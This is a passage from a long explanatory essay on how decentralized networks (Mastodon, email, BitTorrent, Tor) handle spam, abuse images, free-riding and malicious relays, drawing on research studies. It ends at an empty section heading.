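Most volunteer administrators don't have time to investigate thousands of servers, so they copy one another's blocklists. A server's reputation then depends on whoever compiles the popular lists.

*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. The most common reasons were spam, cited by 70% of those 169 servers, harassment (50%) and bots (47%). Of the servers with at least 1,000 users, 45% published a list, compared with 14% of the smallest servers.

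The team also compared five widely circulated lists. One, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server if it appears on at least 15 of 27 source lists, although its curator can override the count and doesn't say whose lists they are. Another, CARIAD, requires 51% agreement among its sources.

These are votes of a kind, and as with other votes on open networks, the voters may not be independent. CARIAD draws on a second list, Do Not Interact, which is itself a selection from CARIAD. FediNuke, another of the five, is a selection from Tier-0. A server that appears on several lists may therefore have been judged by only one person.

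Zhang and colleagues interviewed twelve people, nearly all of them Mastodon moderators, about how they use blocklists. Some worried about coordinated false reports. One described how right-wing users on centralized platforms mass-report queer people until the moderation system bans them, and feared that blocklists would invite the same tactic. Two others wanted to block mastodon.social, one of the biggest servers, because they thought its moderation was poor, but that would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. Large servers are therefore harder to block than small ones, so they can moderate badly with less risk of being cut off.

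Several interviewees used FediCheck, a tool that applied shared lists to a server automatically. A small nonprofit, Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), ran it. In March 2025, IFTAS discontinued the service for lack of support and released the code (IFTAS, 2025).

Mastodon's developers are now building a replacement into the software. The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency is paying €614,000 for this and other work (Mastodon, *Sovereign Tech Agency funding*, 2026). The plan includes support for FIRES, a protocol for sharing moderation recommendations and advisories (NLnet, *FediMod FIRES*). Version 5.0, released on 2 December 2026, contains a first step towards synchronised blocklists, but it will remain behind an experimental setting until the next release (Mastodon, 2026).

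Administrators will be able to apply a list automatically or review each entry first. Applying it automatically saves the most work, but one curator's mistake could then disconnect a server from every subscriber at once.

### Finding illegal images

Blocking works only after someone has noticed a problem. *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (Thiel and DiResta, July 2023) showed how much Mastodon's administrators were failing to notice. The Stanford Internet Observatory researchers checked public posts from 25 of the largest Mastodon servers over two days. They used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known images of child sexual abuse.

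The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* reports that 112 of about 325,000 posts, or roughly 34 in every 100,000, contained a match for known child sexual abuse material. Nearly 2,000 posts used hashtags associated with trading it.

The researchers attribute much of this to the network's structure. A company like Facebook can scan every upload in one place and employ specialists to handle what it finds. On the Fediverse, each server has to repeat that work, usually with volunteers, and at the time Mastodon had no built-in connection to PhotoDNA or any similar tool. The existing tools for recognising images and repeat offenders were designed for a single central operator. *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025) describes how volunteers were also under unusual strain because the number of Mastodon users had risen sharply after Elon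 Musk took over Twitter in October 2022.

Copying between servers makes the problem worse. If one user follows an account that posts illegal images, the user's server may download and store them, so its administrator can end up holding illegal material that nobody on the server posted.

The researchers watched a live feed of posts and noticed that servers often sent no deletion notice after removing an image, which suggested that copies survived on other servers. A participant in *About Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, a discussion on a forum for ActivityPub developers, gave another explanation. When an administrator deletes a whole account, the server sends one notice for the account and none for its posts, and the live feed doesn't show account notices. Some copies that seemed to survive may therefore have been deleted. But the participant also noted that each receiving server has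 to carry out the deletion itself, and the sender can't force it to.

Most of the matches came from one Japanese server, which also limits what the total can show about the whole network, although some came from large mainstream servers. Many Western administrators already block big Japanese servers, partly because some drawn sexual images of minors are legal in Japan and may be illegal elsewhere. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that fear of liability pushes small servers towards blocking too much. Two days of data without a comparison platform also cannot show that Mastodon was worse than its centralized rivals. These caveats do not excuse the 112 matches, which involved images that the authorities already knew about and that any large platform would routinely catch.

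IFTAS tried to supply the missing tool with a shared scanner. Servers sent their posts to IFTAS, which checked the media for known abuse images and helped with the legal reports. Over 26 weeks, eight services with about 450,000 accounts sent in 3.9 million posts, according to IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025). IFTAS's *January 2025 Update* (2025) reports about four matches per 100,000 files, after scanning more than a million files. That is much lower than Stanford's rate, but the two are hard to compare because IFTAS counted files rather than posts. Its few servers had also volunteered for scanning, so they were probably more careful than most.

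Automatic scanning also finds material that human moderators can't. The *Content Classification System Post Mortem* explains that people can use Mastodon's direct messages as free, anonymous storage for illegal images, and that the recipients will never report them. It also describes an attack in which someone uploads an abuse image to a server and then reports the server to the police, hoping for a raid.

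The scanner closed in March 2025 because IFTAS could not pay for it. The basic technology cost more than $60,000 a year, according to IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*, or about two dollars for each of the pilot's 30,000 monthly active users. Legal advice and human review cost far more, and brought the whole organisation's planned annual budget to $1.2 million. IFTAS had appealed to foundations, companies and server operators for a year and raised just under $10,000. A scanner benefits everyone on the network, including people on servers that pay nothing, so each server's operator has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

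Replacements are arriving slowly. In July 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a database of known child sexual abuse images, offered Fediverse administrators a tool for small services. According to IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025), the tool checks each upload and blocks any match before the server stores it. Mastodon plans to add its own optional connection to outside scanners by mid-2027.

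All these tools depend on a central body that decides which images belong in the database. Any server can then run a simple comparison instead of making a hard judgment itself, but the comparison only catches images that someone has already reported.

### Labels instead of blocks

Bluesky, another social network built on an open protocol, tries to avoid punishing a whole server for what a few users do. Since March 2024, it has let anyone run a labelling service, which attaches tags such as "spam" or "graphic" to individual posts or accounts. Users choose which services to subscribe to and whether their app hides posts with a given label, puts a warning over them or shows them normally. The people who judge content therefore don't have to host it, and users who dislike a service's labels can unsubscribe without changing servers or losing followers.

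Labeling a post doesn't remove it, so the system protects only subscribers. Bluesky therefore handles the worst material itself instead of relying on volunteers. It runs a moderation service that users of its official app can't switch off, and it removes accounts. This also gives governments a company to deal with when they pass age-verification laws, whereas the developers of Mastodon's software control only the servers they run.

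Independent labellers have the same funding problems as shared blocklists. IFTAS ran a labeller on Bluesky and closed it in March 2025, along with FediCheck and the scanner.

### How email learned to refuse

Email is older and far larger than Mastodon, and its designers gave it even less protection. Any machine can offer a message to any mail server, and the sender can put anything in the "From" line. Only the IP address, the number that identifies the connecting machine, is hard to fake, because the receiving server has to send replies to it.

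In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began distributing a list of addresses that sent spam. Spamhaus, founded the following year, still runs some of the most widely used lists. Before accepting a message, a server checks the sender's address against a list, which takes a fraction of a second, and refuses the connection if the address is on it.

IP addresses cost more to replace than domain names, so blocklisting them hurts spammers. Spammers responded with a Sybil attack that used stolen identities: they infected home computers and sent spam through them, which gave them many thousands of addresses with clean records. Blocklist operators then began to list whole ranges of home connections, whether or not a particular machine had ever sent spam.

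Three further standards let a receiver check which domain a message comes from:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes the IP addresses that may send its mail, and the receiver checks the connecting machine against them.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature to the message. The receiver checks it with a key that the domain's owner has published, and so also learns whether anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.
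- DMARC connects these checks to the "From" line that the reader sees. The domain there must match one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. The owner also publishes a request for messages that fail: deliver them anyway, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

DKIM enforces test rule (a), that data arrives unaltered, between parties who have never met. It doesn't stop spam directly, because a spammer can buy a domain and sign every message correctly, but it gives the receiver a stable name under which to track a sender's reputation.

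The checks also block some legitimate mail. Many discussion lists add a footer to each message and forward it from their own server, which can make both SPF and DKIM fail. In April 2014, Yahoo asked other providers to reject any mail that had a Yahoo sender address and failed the checks. Providers across the internet began to bounce Yahoo users' posts to discussion lists, and the volunteers who maintained the list software had to rewrite it to work with Yahoo's policy.

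### Terms for bulk senders

For years, senders could ignore these standards with few consequences. That changed in February 2024, when Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders. Google applies its requirements to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo gives no exact number.

Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, although they may use DMARC to ask receivers to deliver failing messages anyway. Marketing messages must let the reader unsubscribe with one click. Senders must also keep their complaint rate below 0.3%, and Google advises them to stay under 0.1%. Fifteen complaints for every 5,000 messages that reach inboxes would break the 0.3% limit.

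Microsoft followed in May 2025 with authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mail service. In November 2025, Google began to delay or reject more of the mail that broke its rules.

The complaint limit is a good answer to a problem like the one raised by rule (c), which forbids help with certain tasks. No program can determine exactly what counts as spam, since one reader may welcome a newsletter that another finds a nuisance. Google instead counts how many readers object. This measure is imperfect, because people sometimes mark newsletters they signed up for as spam, but a sender can understand it and a computer can apply it.

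Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. This is strong evidence that senders complied, but weaker evidence that spam fell, because authenticated messages can still be spam and the figures are Google's own.

### Did size make the difference?

The history of email supports about half of a popular explanation for its success, which is that a few receivers became so large that they could set terms for everyone else.

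Much of spam control predates Gmail. When Gmail opened in 2004, blocklists were seven years old, and filters that learn from examples of spam were already in wide use. A server of any size could protect its own users with these tools. Spammers also depended on companies outside email. In November 2008, two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose machines controlled several large groups of infected computers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds overnight but recovered within months.

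Spam's low response rate also helped email providers. In 2008, Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a spam network and found that nearly 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases. With so few buyers, even a filter that misses some spam can make sending it unprofitable.

The large receivers had the power to change how other people send mail. SPF and DKIM date from the mid-2000s, but a small provider that refused all mail without them would mainly have annoyed its own customers, who would have stopped receiving messages such as bank statements. Businesses need to reach Gmail's users, so senders adopted the standards when Google asked them to. The same imbalance stopped two Mastodon moderators from blocking mastodon.social.

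Large receivers can also detect abuse that small ones miss. A spammer who sends three messages to each of ten thousand small servers looks harmless to each of them, whereas Gmail receives a large share of such a campaign in one place. Small servers can get a similar view by pooling their observations in a shared blocklist, but this gives whoever runs the list the power to judge senders. In email, either a few large receivers or the operators of a few large blocklists have made most of the important decisions.

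Email providers' refusals have not stopped people from sending spam. Kaspersky, a security company, found that spam made up about 47% of all email in 2024, down from about 85% in 2009. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam. As on Mastodon, a server's refusal protects its own users.

### What it costs small senders

A new mail server starts with no reputation, which large providers treat as a warning sign. Companies that send a lot of mail "warm up" a new address by gradually sending more over several weeks. This is email's version of the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. It works much better for a company that sends mail steadily than for a village choir that writes to its members twice a month.

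Small senders can also be blocked because of other people's spam, since some blocklists cover all of a hosting company's addresses if enough of its customers send it. Several cloud companies don't let new customers send mail directly. In 2022 Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish engineer, published an essay about giving up a personal mail server after 23 years. Fenollosa had followed the technical rules, but the big providers still rejected the server's messages or dropped them without notice.

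People who run small mail servers fall below the 5,000-message threshold, so the strictest of the 2024 rules don't apply to them. They still have to authenticate their mail and get past the providers' filters. Providers keep the workings of these filters secret because spammers would exploit a full explanation. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail landed in Gmail's spam folder. That average covers billions of messages, most of them from large, well-known senders, so a small server could lose half its mail without visibly changing the average.

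## How BitTorrent rewards cooperation

Administrators can block a Mastodon or email server because it stays around long enough to develop a bad reputation. Most BitTorrent users don't stay long enough to develop one. They connect for a few hours or even minutes to download a file, and they exchange parts of it with strangers they may never meet again.

BitTorrent clients, the programs people use to download files, reject almost all altered data. They also get people to upload while they download, though less reliably than the protocol's designer hoped. They do little to make people keep uploading once they have a copy, and the websites that wanted this had to start keeping central records.

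### How a client checks a piece

To share a file, a user first creates a small description of it, called a .torrent file, and puts that on a website. According to Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, the .torrent file contains the shared file's name and length, the address of a server called a tracker, and a series of hashes. The tracker helps peers, the users exchanging the file, find one another. A hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from some data. If even one bit of the data changes, the hash changes unpredictably.

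Suppose a university publishes a 100-megabyte program. BitTorrent typically cuts files into quarter-megabyte pieces, so this one has 400. The .torrent file contains a 20-byte hash of each piece, or 8,000 bytes of hashes in total.

A student's client now needs piece 217. It requests the piece in sixteen parts of 16 kilobytes, perhaps from several peers, and one peer sends garbage. When all the parts have arrived, the client computes the hash of the whole piece and compares it with the 217th hash in the .torrent file. The hashes differ, so the client throws the piece away and requests it again. It doesn't offer the piece to anyone else until the hashes match, so the garbage doesn't spread further.

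To substitute a different piece, a peer would have to find one with the same hash. Cohen chose SHA-1, a formula with 2^160 possible results, far too many to search by trial and error. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to design both files, so their method doesn't help someone alter an existing file. A newer version of the protocol uses a stronger formula.

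This check enforces rule (a), unaltered data, between strangers. The client doesn't need a vote or any information about the sender, and an attacker can't get more altered data accepted by using a thousand false names instead of one.

An attacker can still waste people's time by sending one bad part, which spoils a whole piece. *On Thieves and Terrorists in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Schmid, 2007) describes how Azureus, then a popular client, recorded which peer had sent most of a bad piece and tried to get the entire piece from that peer. This made it possible to identify and ban the culprit.

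### Files that pass the check and still do harm

The client compares data with the hashes in the .torrent file. This confirms that the user received exactly what the file's creator published, but not that the content is safe or correctly named. If a criminal names a virus after a new film and publishes correct hashes for it, every piece passes the check.

Such fakes were common on file-sharing networks. In 2006 Andrew Kalafut and colleagues studied LimeWire, a network on which users searched one another's shared folders. They found malware in 68% of the programs and archives that came up in their searches. Three kinds accounted for nearly all of it, so a filter that blocked files of a few characteristic sizes would have stopped most of it.

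Fakes on BitTorrent were harder to filter. *TorrentGuard* (2011), a study of the people who publish them, found that about 35% of the files were fake and that a few dozen publishers were responsible for 90% of those. Some fakes contained a link to malware rather than the malware itself, for example in a video that told viewers to install a special player. A filter based on file size doesn't work against these, and a virus scan of the download may well find nothing.

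BitTorrent clients can't tell whether a file's name matches its contents, so people who run websites have done this instead. In 2004, volunteer moderators removed fakes from Suprnova, then the most popular BitTorrent site, and The Pirate Bay later put a badge next to the names of uploaders it trusted. Users still relied on a central authority to find out what they were downloading, even though peers could transfer the data without one.

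### Repaying peers every ten seconds

Hashes don't make anyone upload. A peer that only downloads saves its own bandwidth and uses up other people's, and if every peer did this, only the original publisher would be left to supply the file. Cohen's solution is a procedure by which each client decides whom to serve:

- By default, a client uploads to four peers at a time. It refuses the others for the moment, which Cohen calls choking them.
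- Every ten seconds, the client reviews how fast each peer has been sending it data, averaged over about 20 seconds, and picks the fastest.
- One peer at a time gets uploads on trial, however little it has sent. The trial passes to another peer every 30 seconds. Cohen calls this optimistic unchoking.
- If a peer sends no piece for over a minute, the client stops uploading to it except on trial.

Suppose five peers send Anna's client 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 kilobytes per second. Her client uploads to the four fastest. If the slowest peer raises its rate to 25, then at the next review it replaces the peer that sends 20.

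This is a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. The trial upload is the first move. It lets Anna's client find faster partners, and it gives newcomers, who have nothing to trade yet, their first pieces.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers start at a disadvantage, but BitTorrent gives them a little data before they have contributed any. It can do this because clients that follow Cohen's procedure judge peers on their transfers over the last few seconds, so a peer that takes a new name escapes very little of its history. Cohen had tried long-term totals, but they worked badly because the value of a connection changes quickly.

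However, a popular file may have hundreds of peers, and each offers its own 30 seconds of uploading without requiring anything in return. Seeds, the peers that already have the whole file, also upload without needing anything back. The choking procedure isn't part of the protocol itself, so a client that ignores it can still take part.

### Clients built to take more than they give

In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues (2006) built BitThief, a client that never uploads any real data. It opens as many connections as possible and keeps asking the tracker for more peers, so it collects many trial uploads and finds many seeds. No tracker banned it in the tests. According to Schmid, one of its developers, all its downloads finished. They were fast when a file had many seeds. BitThief did badly only when there was a single fast seed, because the other peers were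 busy trading with one another and had little to spare beyond the trial uploads.

BitThief gained nothing by claiming to have pieces it didn't have or by using several identities from one internet address.

At about the same time, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues built a similar client, described in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*. They modified an existing client so that it uploaded nothing and connected to every peer it could find, then ran it beside an unmodified copy on 15 public downloads, once each. The free-riding client finished first in 12. The exceptions were downloads with few peers, where an ordinary client could already find nearly every peer.

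The team also tested what happens when many people free-ride. About 300 peers on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, downloaded a 12-megabyte file, with every connection limited to the same speed.

| Share of free-riders | Average time for free-riders | Average time for honest peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 seconds |
| 10% | 823 seconds | 872 seconds |
| 40% | 1,299 seconds | 1,290 seconds |
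| 60% | 1,720 seconds | 1,581 seconds |

Uploading gave peers faster downloads than free-riding only once most peers had stopped uploading, because there were then too few free uploads to supply all the free-riders. By that point, honest peers took more than twice as long to download as they would have without any free-riders, so tit-for-tat punishes free-riding too late to prevent the damage.

Sirivianos and colleagues also had free-riders disconnect after each gift and return as apparent newcomers. The constant reconnections made it harder for honest peers to find each other, so the file spread more slowly and everyone's downloads took longer. When free-riders made up 10% of peers, their own average download time rose from 823 to 852 seconds.

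Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), looked for the least a client must send its partners to receive data in return. From measurements of real users' connections, they calculated that a client sending 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut this rate to 15 and lower its chance of receiving data in return by only 1%. Cutting the rate further, from 15 to 10, would lower that chance by about 40%.

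The BitTyrant client estimates two rates for each peer p, the lowest upload rate that earns repayment, u_p, and the download rate it gets in return, d_p. It ranks the peers by d_p / u_p and uploads to them in that order, highest first, until it runs out of upload capacity. BitTyrant refines its estimate of u_p by lowering it by 10% when a peer repays for three rounds in a row and raising it by 20% when the peer fails to repay.

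Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and an ordinary client side by side on 114 public downloads, with the same upload limit. In the median case, BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast, and in a quarter of cases it was at least twice as fast.

In a PlanetLab test, all 350 machines ran BitTyrant. As long as every machine still uploaded as much as it could, downloads became faster, because BitTyrant made better use of fast connections. But BitTyrant also shows its user when uploading more brings no further benefit. When the fastest machines capped their uploads at that point, the average download time of a slow machine rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Most of BitTorrent's speed had come from a small minority of peers with fast connections, which uploaded far more than tit-for-tat required.

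*BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008), by Dave Levin and colleagues, explains why BitTyrant's method works. Peers in effect use their upload speed to bid for a share of another peer's uploads, and the winners get equal shares however much they bid. The best bid is therefore just above the lowest winning one. Levin and colleagues found that if clients instead divided their uploads in proportion to what each peer sends them, they would gain almost nothing by breaking the rules.

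*Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers proved that a peer in this kind of exchange can at most double what it would have received honestly if it splits itself into several identities.

Neither BitThief nor BitTyrant ruined BitTorrent. Schmid counted about 100 internet addresses a day using BitThief in 2007, while Piatek and colleagues had found more than 300,000 BitTorrent addresses in two days the year before. Piatek's group concluded that BitTorrent works because "most people use client software as-is without trying to cheat the system". The developers of the popular clients therefore enforced much of the cooperation through the default settings they chose. If one of them had shipped a client that uploaded nothing, it could have done much more damage than a few hundred clever users could.

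### Private trackers

Tit-for-tat stops working when a download ends. A peer with the complete file needs nothing more from the others, so they can neither reward nor punish it. Cohen noted that people frequently stopped uploading at this point, although staying for a while was considered polite. In measurements from 2003 and 2004, 83% of peers left within an hour of finishing. If too many leave, the remaining peers may all lack the same piece and be unable to complete the file.

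Some BitTorrent communities responded by setting up private trackers. These usually admit people by invitation and give each member an account. The tracker records how much each member uploads and downloads, and the administrators warn and then expel those whose ratio of uploads to downloads is too low. Expulsion deters cheating because new invitations are hard to get, which makes it hard to rejoin under another name.

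*Public and private BitTorrent communities* (Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues) used data from 508,269 peers to compare two public and three private communities in late 2009.

| Community | Main rule | Average seeds per downloader | Median seeding time | Median download speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (public) | None | 2.6 | 1.8 hours | 333 kbit/s |
| EZTV (public) | None | 6.6 | 4.7 hours | 294 kbit/s |
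| TVTorrents (private) | Downloads cost credit earned by uploading | 104.5 | 17.9 hours | 1,362 kbit/s |
| TorrentLeech (private) | Overall ratio of at least 0.4 | 25.4 | 16.8 hours | 1,030 kbit/s |
| PolishTracker (private) | Overall ratio of at least 0.55 | 63.8 | 20.2 hours | 1,331 kbit/s |

About two hours after a file's release on TVTorrents, seeds were so plentiful that they supplied nearly all the data, and tit-for-tat between downloaders hardly mattered any more. The three private communities had considerably different rules, but their members seeded for similar lengths of time. Meulpolder and colleagues concluded that having some rule mattered more than its details.

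The ratio rules probably don't explain the whole difference. People who bother to get an invitation are likely to be keener sharers to begin with, and some private members used dedicated servers that uploaded around the clock. Nearly half the peers in the public communities were also behind firewalls or similar barriers that blocked incoming connections, compared with a fifth to a third in the private ones.

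Private trackers have also stayed much smaller than the public sites. PolishTracker had 20,000 members, while The Pirate Bay had around 21 million users active at any moment. *Credit Mining*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, attributes the private trackers' small size to their credit systems, because keeping a good record takes considerable effort and casual users don't bother.

### Willing members with bad ratios

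A ratio rule can penalize members who are willing to share. Every byte that one member downloads is a byte that another uploads, so the community's overall ratio of uploads to downloads is always 1, and a member can rise above 1 only if others fall below it. Suppose ten members each download 10 gigabytes from one another, and two with fast connections supply 60 of the 100 gigabytes. The other eight have then uploaded 40 gigabytes and downloaded 80, a combined ratio of 0.5. Many trackers would expel them, even if they never turned their computers off.

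Jia, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *From user experience to strategies*, found this at CHDBits, a private tracker with 31,547 members and a minimum ratio of 0.7. The median seeding time was more than 1,100 days, and the median downloading time was less than 70 days. The tracker counts each file separately, so ten hours of seeding two files adds twenty hours. Members with ratios between 0.7 and 1, who were close to expulsion, also seeded for much longer than they downloaded.

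Users had trouble finding anyone to upload to. Of the files that had at least one active peer, 80% had nobody downloading them, and half of the rest had more than six seeds for every downloader. The surplus of seeds may be even larger, since *Inaccuracy in Private BitTorrent Measurements* reports that most published figures for seeds per downloader are at least 16% to 45% too low. The sites don't count peers who share only part of a collection.

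Jia and colleagues followed one popular new 11.7-gigabyte release for a week. Sixty percent of the people involved uploaded less than 10 gigabytes, so their ratios for this file were below 1. The top 5% uploaded more than 50 gigabytes each. How long people seeded made little difference to how much they uploaded. Those who uploaded the most had fast connections or started early, when many others still needed the file.

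Members who understand this have a reason to download new releases they don't want, so they can earn credit by sharing them. That adds to the rush at the start and leaves latecomers even fewer chances to share. A shortage of credit can also make members afraid to download anything. *BitTorrent or BitCrunch*, a paper by the file-sharing software team Tribler, looked for evidence of such a shortage.

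Administrators have tried to put more credit into circulation. Some temporarily stop counting downloads of certain files, or count uploads double. TVTorrents gave 1.5 credits instead of one for each byte of a file that had too few seeds. Jia and colleagues suggested that administrators also consider seeding time before they expel anyone, so that members who stay online but have nobody to upload to can remain. This would reward members for being available, which they can control, but it would also reward them for leaving a computer on to share files that nobody wants.

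### Who checks the numbers

The tracker doesn't carry the data, so it can't measure who uploads what and relies on reports from each member's own client. BitThief falsely reported large uploads, and one community's tracker accepted a ratio of 1.4 from it although it had uploaded nothing. With around 300 connections in each case, BitThief then downloaded about four times as fast in that community as on a public network. The community's rule was meant to stop free-riding, but it had brought together many generous uploaders whom a client could exploit by sending false reports.

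*On the detection of cheating on private BitTorrent trackers* (Amanshauser, 2009) presents two ways to catch such lies. One compares the reports of everyone sharing a file. If they claim to have uploaded 80 gigabytes in total but downloaded only 50, someone is lying. The totals don't show who, so the other method combines the records of many files and identifies as suspects the members who are repeatedly present when the totals don't match. Both methods worked in Amanshauser's tests, even when cheaters tried to avoid detection.

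Wicht and colleagues propose replacing self-reports with signed receipts. When a peer receives a piece and verifies its hash, its client signs a receipt for the sender, which passes its receipts to the tracker. In their prototype, this slowed transfers by less than 5% at typical piece sizes. A member can no longer invent uploads alone, but two friends can still sign for a transfer that never took place, and so can one person with two accounts. The scheme therefore still depends on a tracker that is careful about whom it admits.

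The proposal also tries to keep members' records from being lost when the one server that holds them shuts down. In 2007 police shut down OiNK, a private music tracker, and its members lost the ratios they had built up over years. Other trackers soon replaced it, but many admitted people only by invitation, and none could verify what a former OiNK member had contributed. Wicht and colleagues would store the ratios on a blockchain so that a successor could take them over. The tracker would still write the entries, so a community that didn't trust its operator would have to run the tracker inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the operator can't tamper with.

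The rules that BitTorrent's peers enforce without a record-keeper all rely on what a peer can observe itself. A peer can reject a bad piece on arrival and drop a slow partner ten seconds later. But seeding is a favour to strangers who will never be able to return it, so someone else has to keep a record of it.

None of these methods restricts what people share. A client handles a piece of a pirated film the same way it handles a piece of a free operating system, so film owners had to turn to the courts.

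## How Tor removes harmful relays

A private BitTorrent tracker can expel members because one server keeps everyone's account. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, also depends on a central record, but nine servers run by different operators decide its contents by majority vote.

Volunteers run most of Tor's roughly 10,000 relays, the servers that carry its traffic. Suppose a journalist opens a ministry's website in Tor Browser. The browser picks three relays and encrypts the request in three layers, and each relay removes one layer. The operator of the first relay, called the guard, can see the journalist's internet address but not the destination. The middle relay's operator can see only which relays come before and after it. The exit relay contacts the website, so its operator can see the destination but not the journalist's address.

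This protection fails if one party runs both the guard and the exit, because that party can match the timing of traffic at the two ends. A dishonest exit operator can also read or change any traffic that isn't encrypted between the browser and the website.

### The list that every client downloads

Anyone can start a relay, but Tor clients, the programs on users' computers, build paths only from relays on an official list. Servers called directory authorities vote on that list every hour and sign the result, which every client downloads. Tor's software contains the authorities' addresses, so a newcomer can't simply set up another one.

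Nine authorities vote on relays, according to nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (October 2026). Three are in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in the Netherlands, Canada, Sweden and Austria. Their hosts include the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and Riseup, an activist technology collective.

Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes* sets the rule that a relay gets onto the list only if more than half of all authorities, currently five of nine, include it. Authorities that miss a vote still count towards the total. Keeping a relay out therefore takes five authorities when all nine vote, but only four when one is absent, because just four others remain to include it. One was absent on 13 November 2026, when the other eight produced a list of 9,420 relays (Tor Project's *Consensus Health*).

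The voting system is the third version of Tor's directory protocol. According to the slides for *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, clients at first trusted the newest document signed by any authority, so a single dishonest authority could mislead them, and each additional authority made the network less secure. In the second version, clients combined the lists of several authorities themselves, but this used a lot of bandwidth, and clients with different sets of documents behaved in recognisably different ways.

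The current version of the protocol is meant to withstand a dishonest minority of authorities. Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2024) found a flaw that allowed equivocation, in which a dishonest authority sends different versions of its vote to other authorities. Tor's votes are signed and follow a timetable, so honest authorities could detect this, but only if the protocol makes them compare the votes they received.

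### From a report to a removal

The Tor Project, the nonprofit that develops the software, has a Network Health team that looks for bad relays. gk (2022), in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, describes how a removal works. (gk is Georg Koppen, who works on the problem at the Tor Project.)

1. A volunteer reports a relay, or the team's own monitoring turns up something odd.
2. The team tries to solve the problem with the operator, since many faults are innocent. For example, people who run several relays are supposed to declare them as a "family", so that clients never use two of them in one path, and some forget.
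3. If that doesn't work, or if the relay is plainly malicious, the team proposes that the authorities reject it.
4. The people who run the authorities decide whether to follow the proposal. The Tor Project's staff cannot remove a relay themselves.
5. If enough authorities agree, the relay is missing from the next hourly list. Its owner can leave it running, but clients stop using it once they have the new list.

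So a removal takes effect across the whole network, unlike a block on Mastodon.

The authorities can also give a relay the milder "BadExit" mark. Clients then stop using it as an exit but may still use it elsewhere in a path. The mark needs a majority of only those authorities that vote on it. Five of the eight voting authorities did so on 13 November, so three votes would have been enough. In March, an automatic notice from the Tor Project (2026) showed that three authorities wanted to mark a certain relay and a fourth did not. Another mark, "MiddleOnly", confines a relay to the middle position, where it can do less harm.

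New relays also have to wait before they get sensitive positions. An authority does not recommend a relay as a guard until it has had a record of the relay for at least eight days. This wait is another example of the dues for newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model, and it gives the team time to notice a suspicious group.

### KAX17

The Tor Project's worst known failure involved a group of relays that nusenu, a pseudonymous outside researcher, named KAX17. In December 2020, the Tor Project's staff noticed that dozens of relays had been joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappearing. They suspected a bug in Tor's code.

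In September 2021 the team found new relays that seemed to have one operator but declared no family and gave no contact address. The directory authorities rejected these, but similar ones kept arriving. At the end of October, an anonymous user's tip led the team to a larger group. *Recent rejection of relays* (Koppen, 2021) reports that the authorities removed roughly 600 relays on 9 November. None was an exit, and nearly all could serve only as middle relays. The monthly arrivals and the flood of new relays then stopped, so KAX17's operator was probably behind both.

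gk wrote that KAX17 had been active "for months, maybe years". This is a generous way to put it. The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* (2021) traces the group back to at least 2017, and Gizmodo reported that the authorities had already removed many of its servers in October 2019, after which it immediately began to rebuild.

At one point, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through a KAX17 relay, a 35% chance of passing through one in the middle and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one, according to figures quoted from The Record's article. If those chances held at the same time, KAX17 controlled both ends of up to about 0.8% of paths (0.16 × 0.05). The risk was much greater for users whose entry relay, or guard, belonged to KAX17. A client keeps the same guard for a long time but changes exits often, so these users would probably get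 a KAX17 exit eventually.

Nobody has shown that KAX17 used its relays to identify anyone. A relay that only watches traffic still forwards it exactly as an honest relay does, so no outside test can detect the watching. The authorities instead enforced a rule against hiding that many relays have the same operator. This rule is stricter than necessary, since some people who break it mean no harm, but violations leave evidence.

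KAX17's operator also seems to have joined the debate about removals. According to nusenu, some of the group's early servers listed an email address that someone later used to join a Tor mailing list and argue against removing the relays (The Record).

gk gave three reasons for the failure. The Tor Project had put too little work into tools for finding bad relays. Volunteers, staff and authorities had not always trusted one another. Most importantly, the organisation lacked the money and staff to monitor the network properly. It had set up the Network Health team in January 2020, almost two years before the removal, but gk acknowledged that dedicated staff alone did not solve the problem.

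### Why some groups last longer than others

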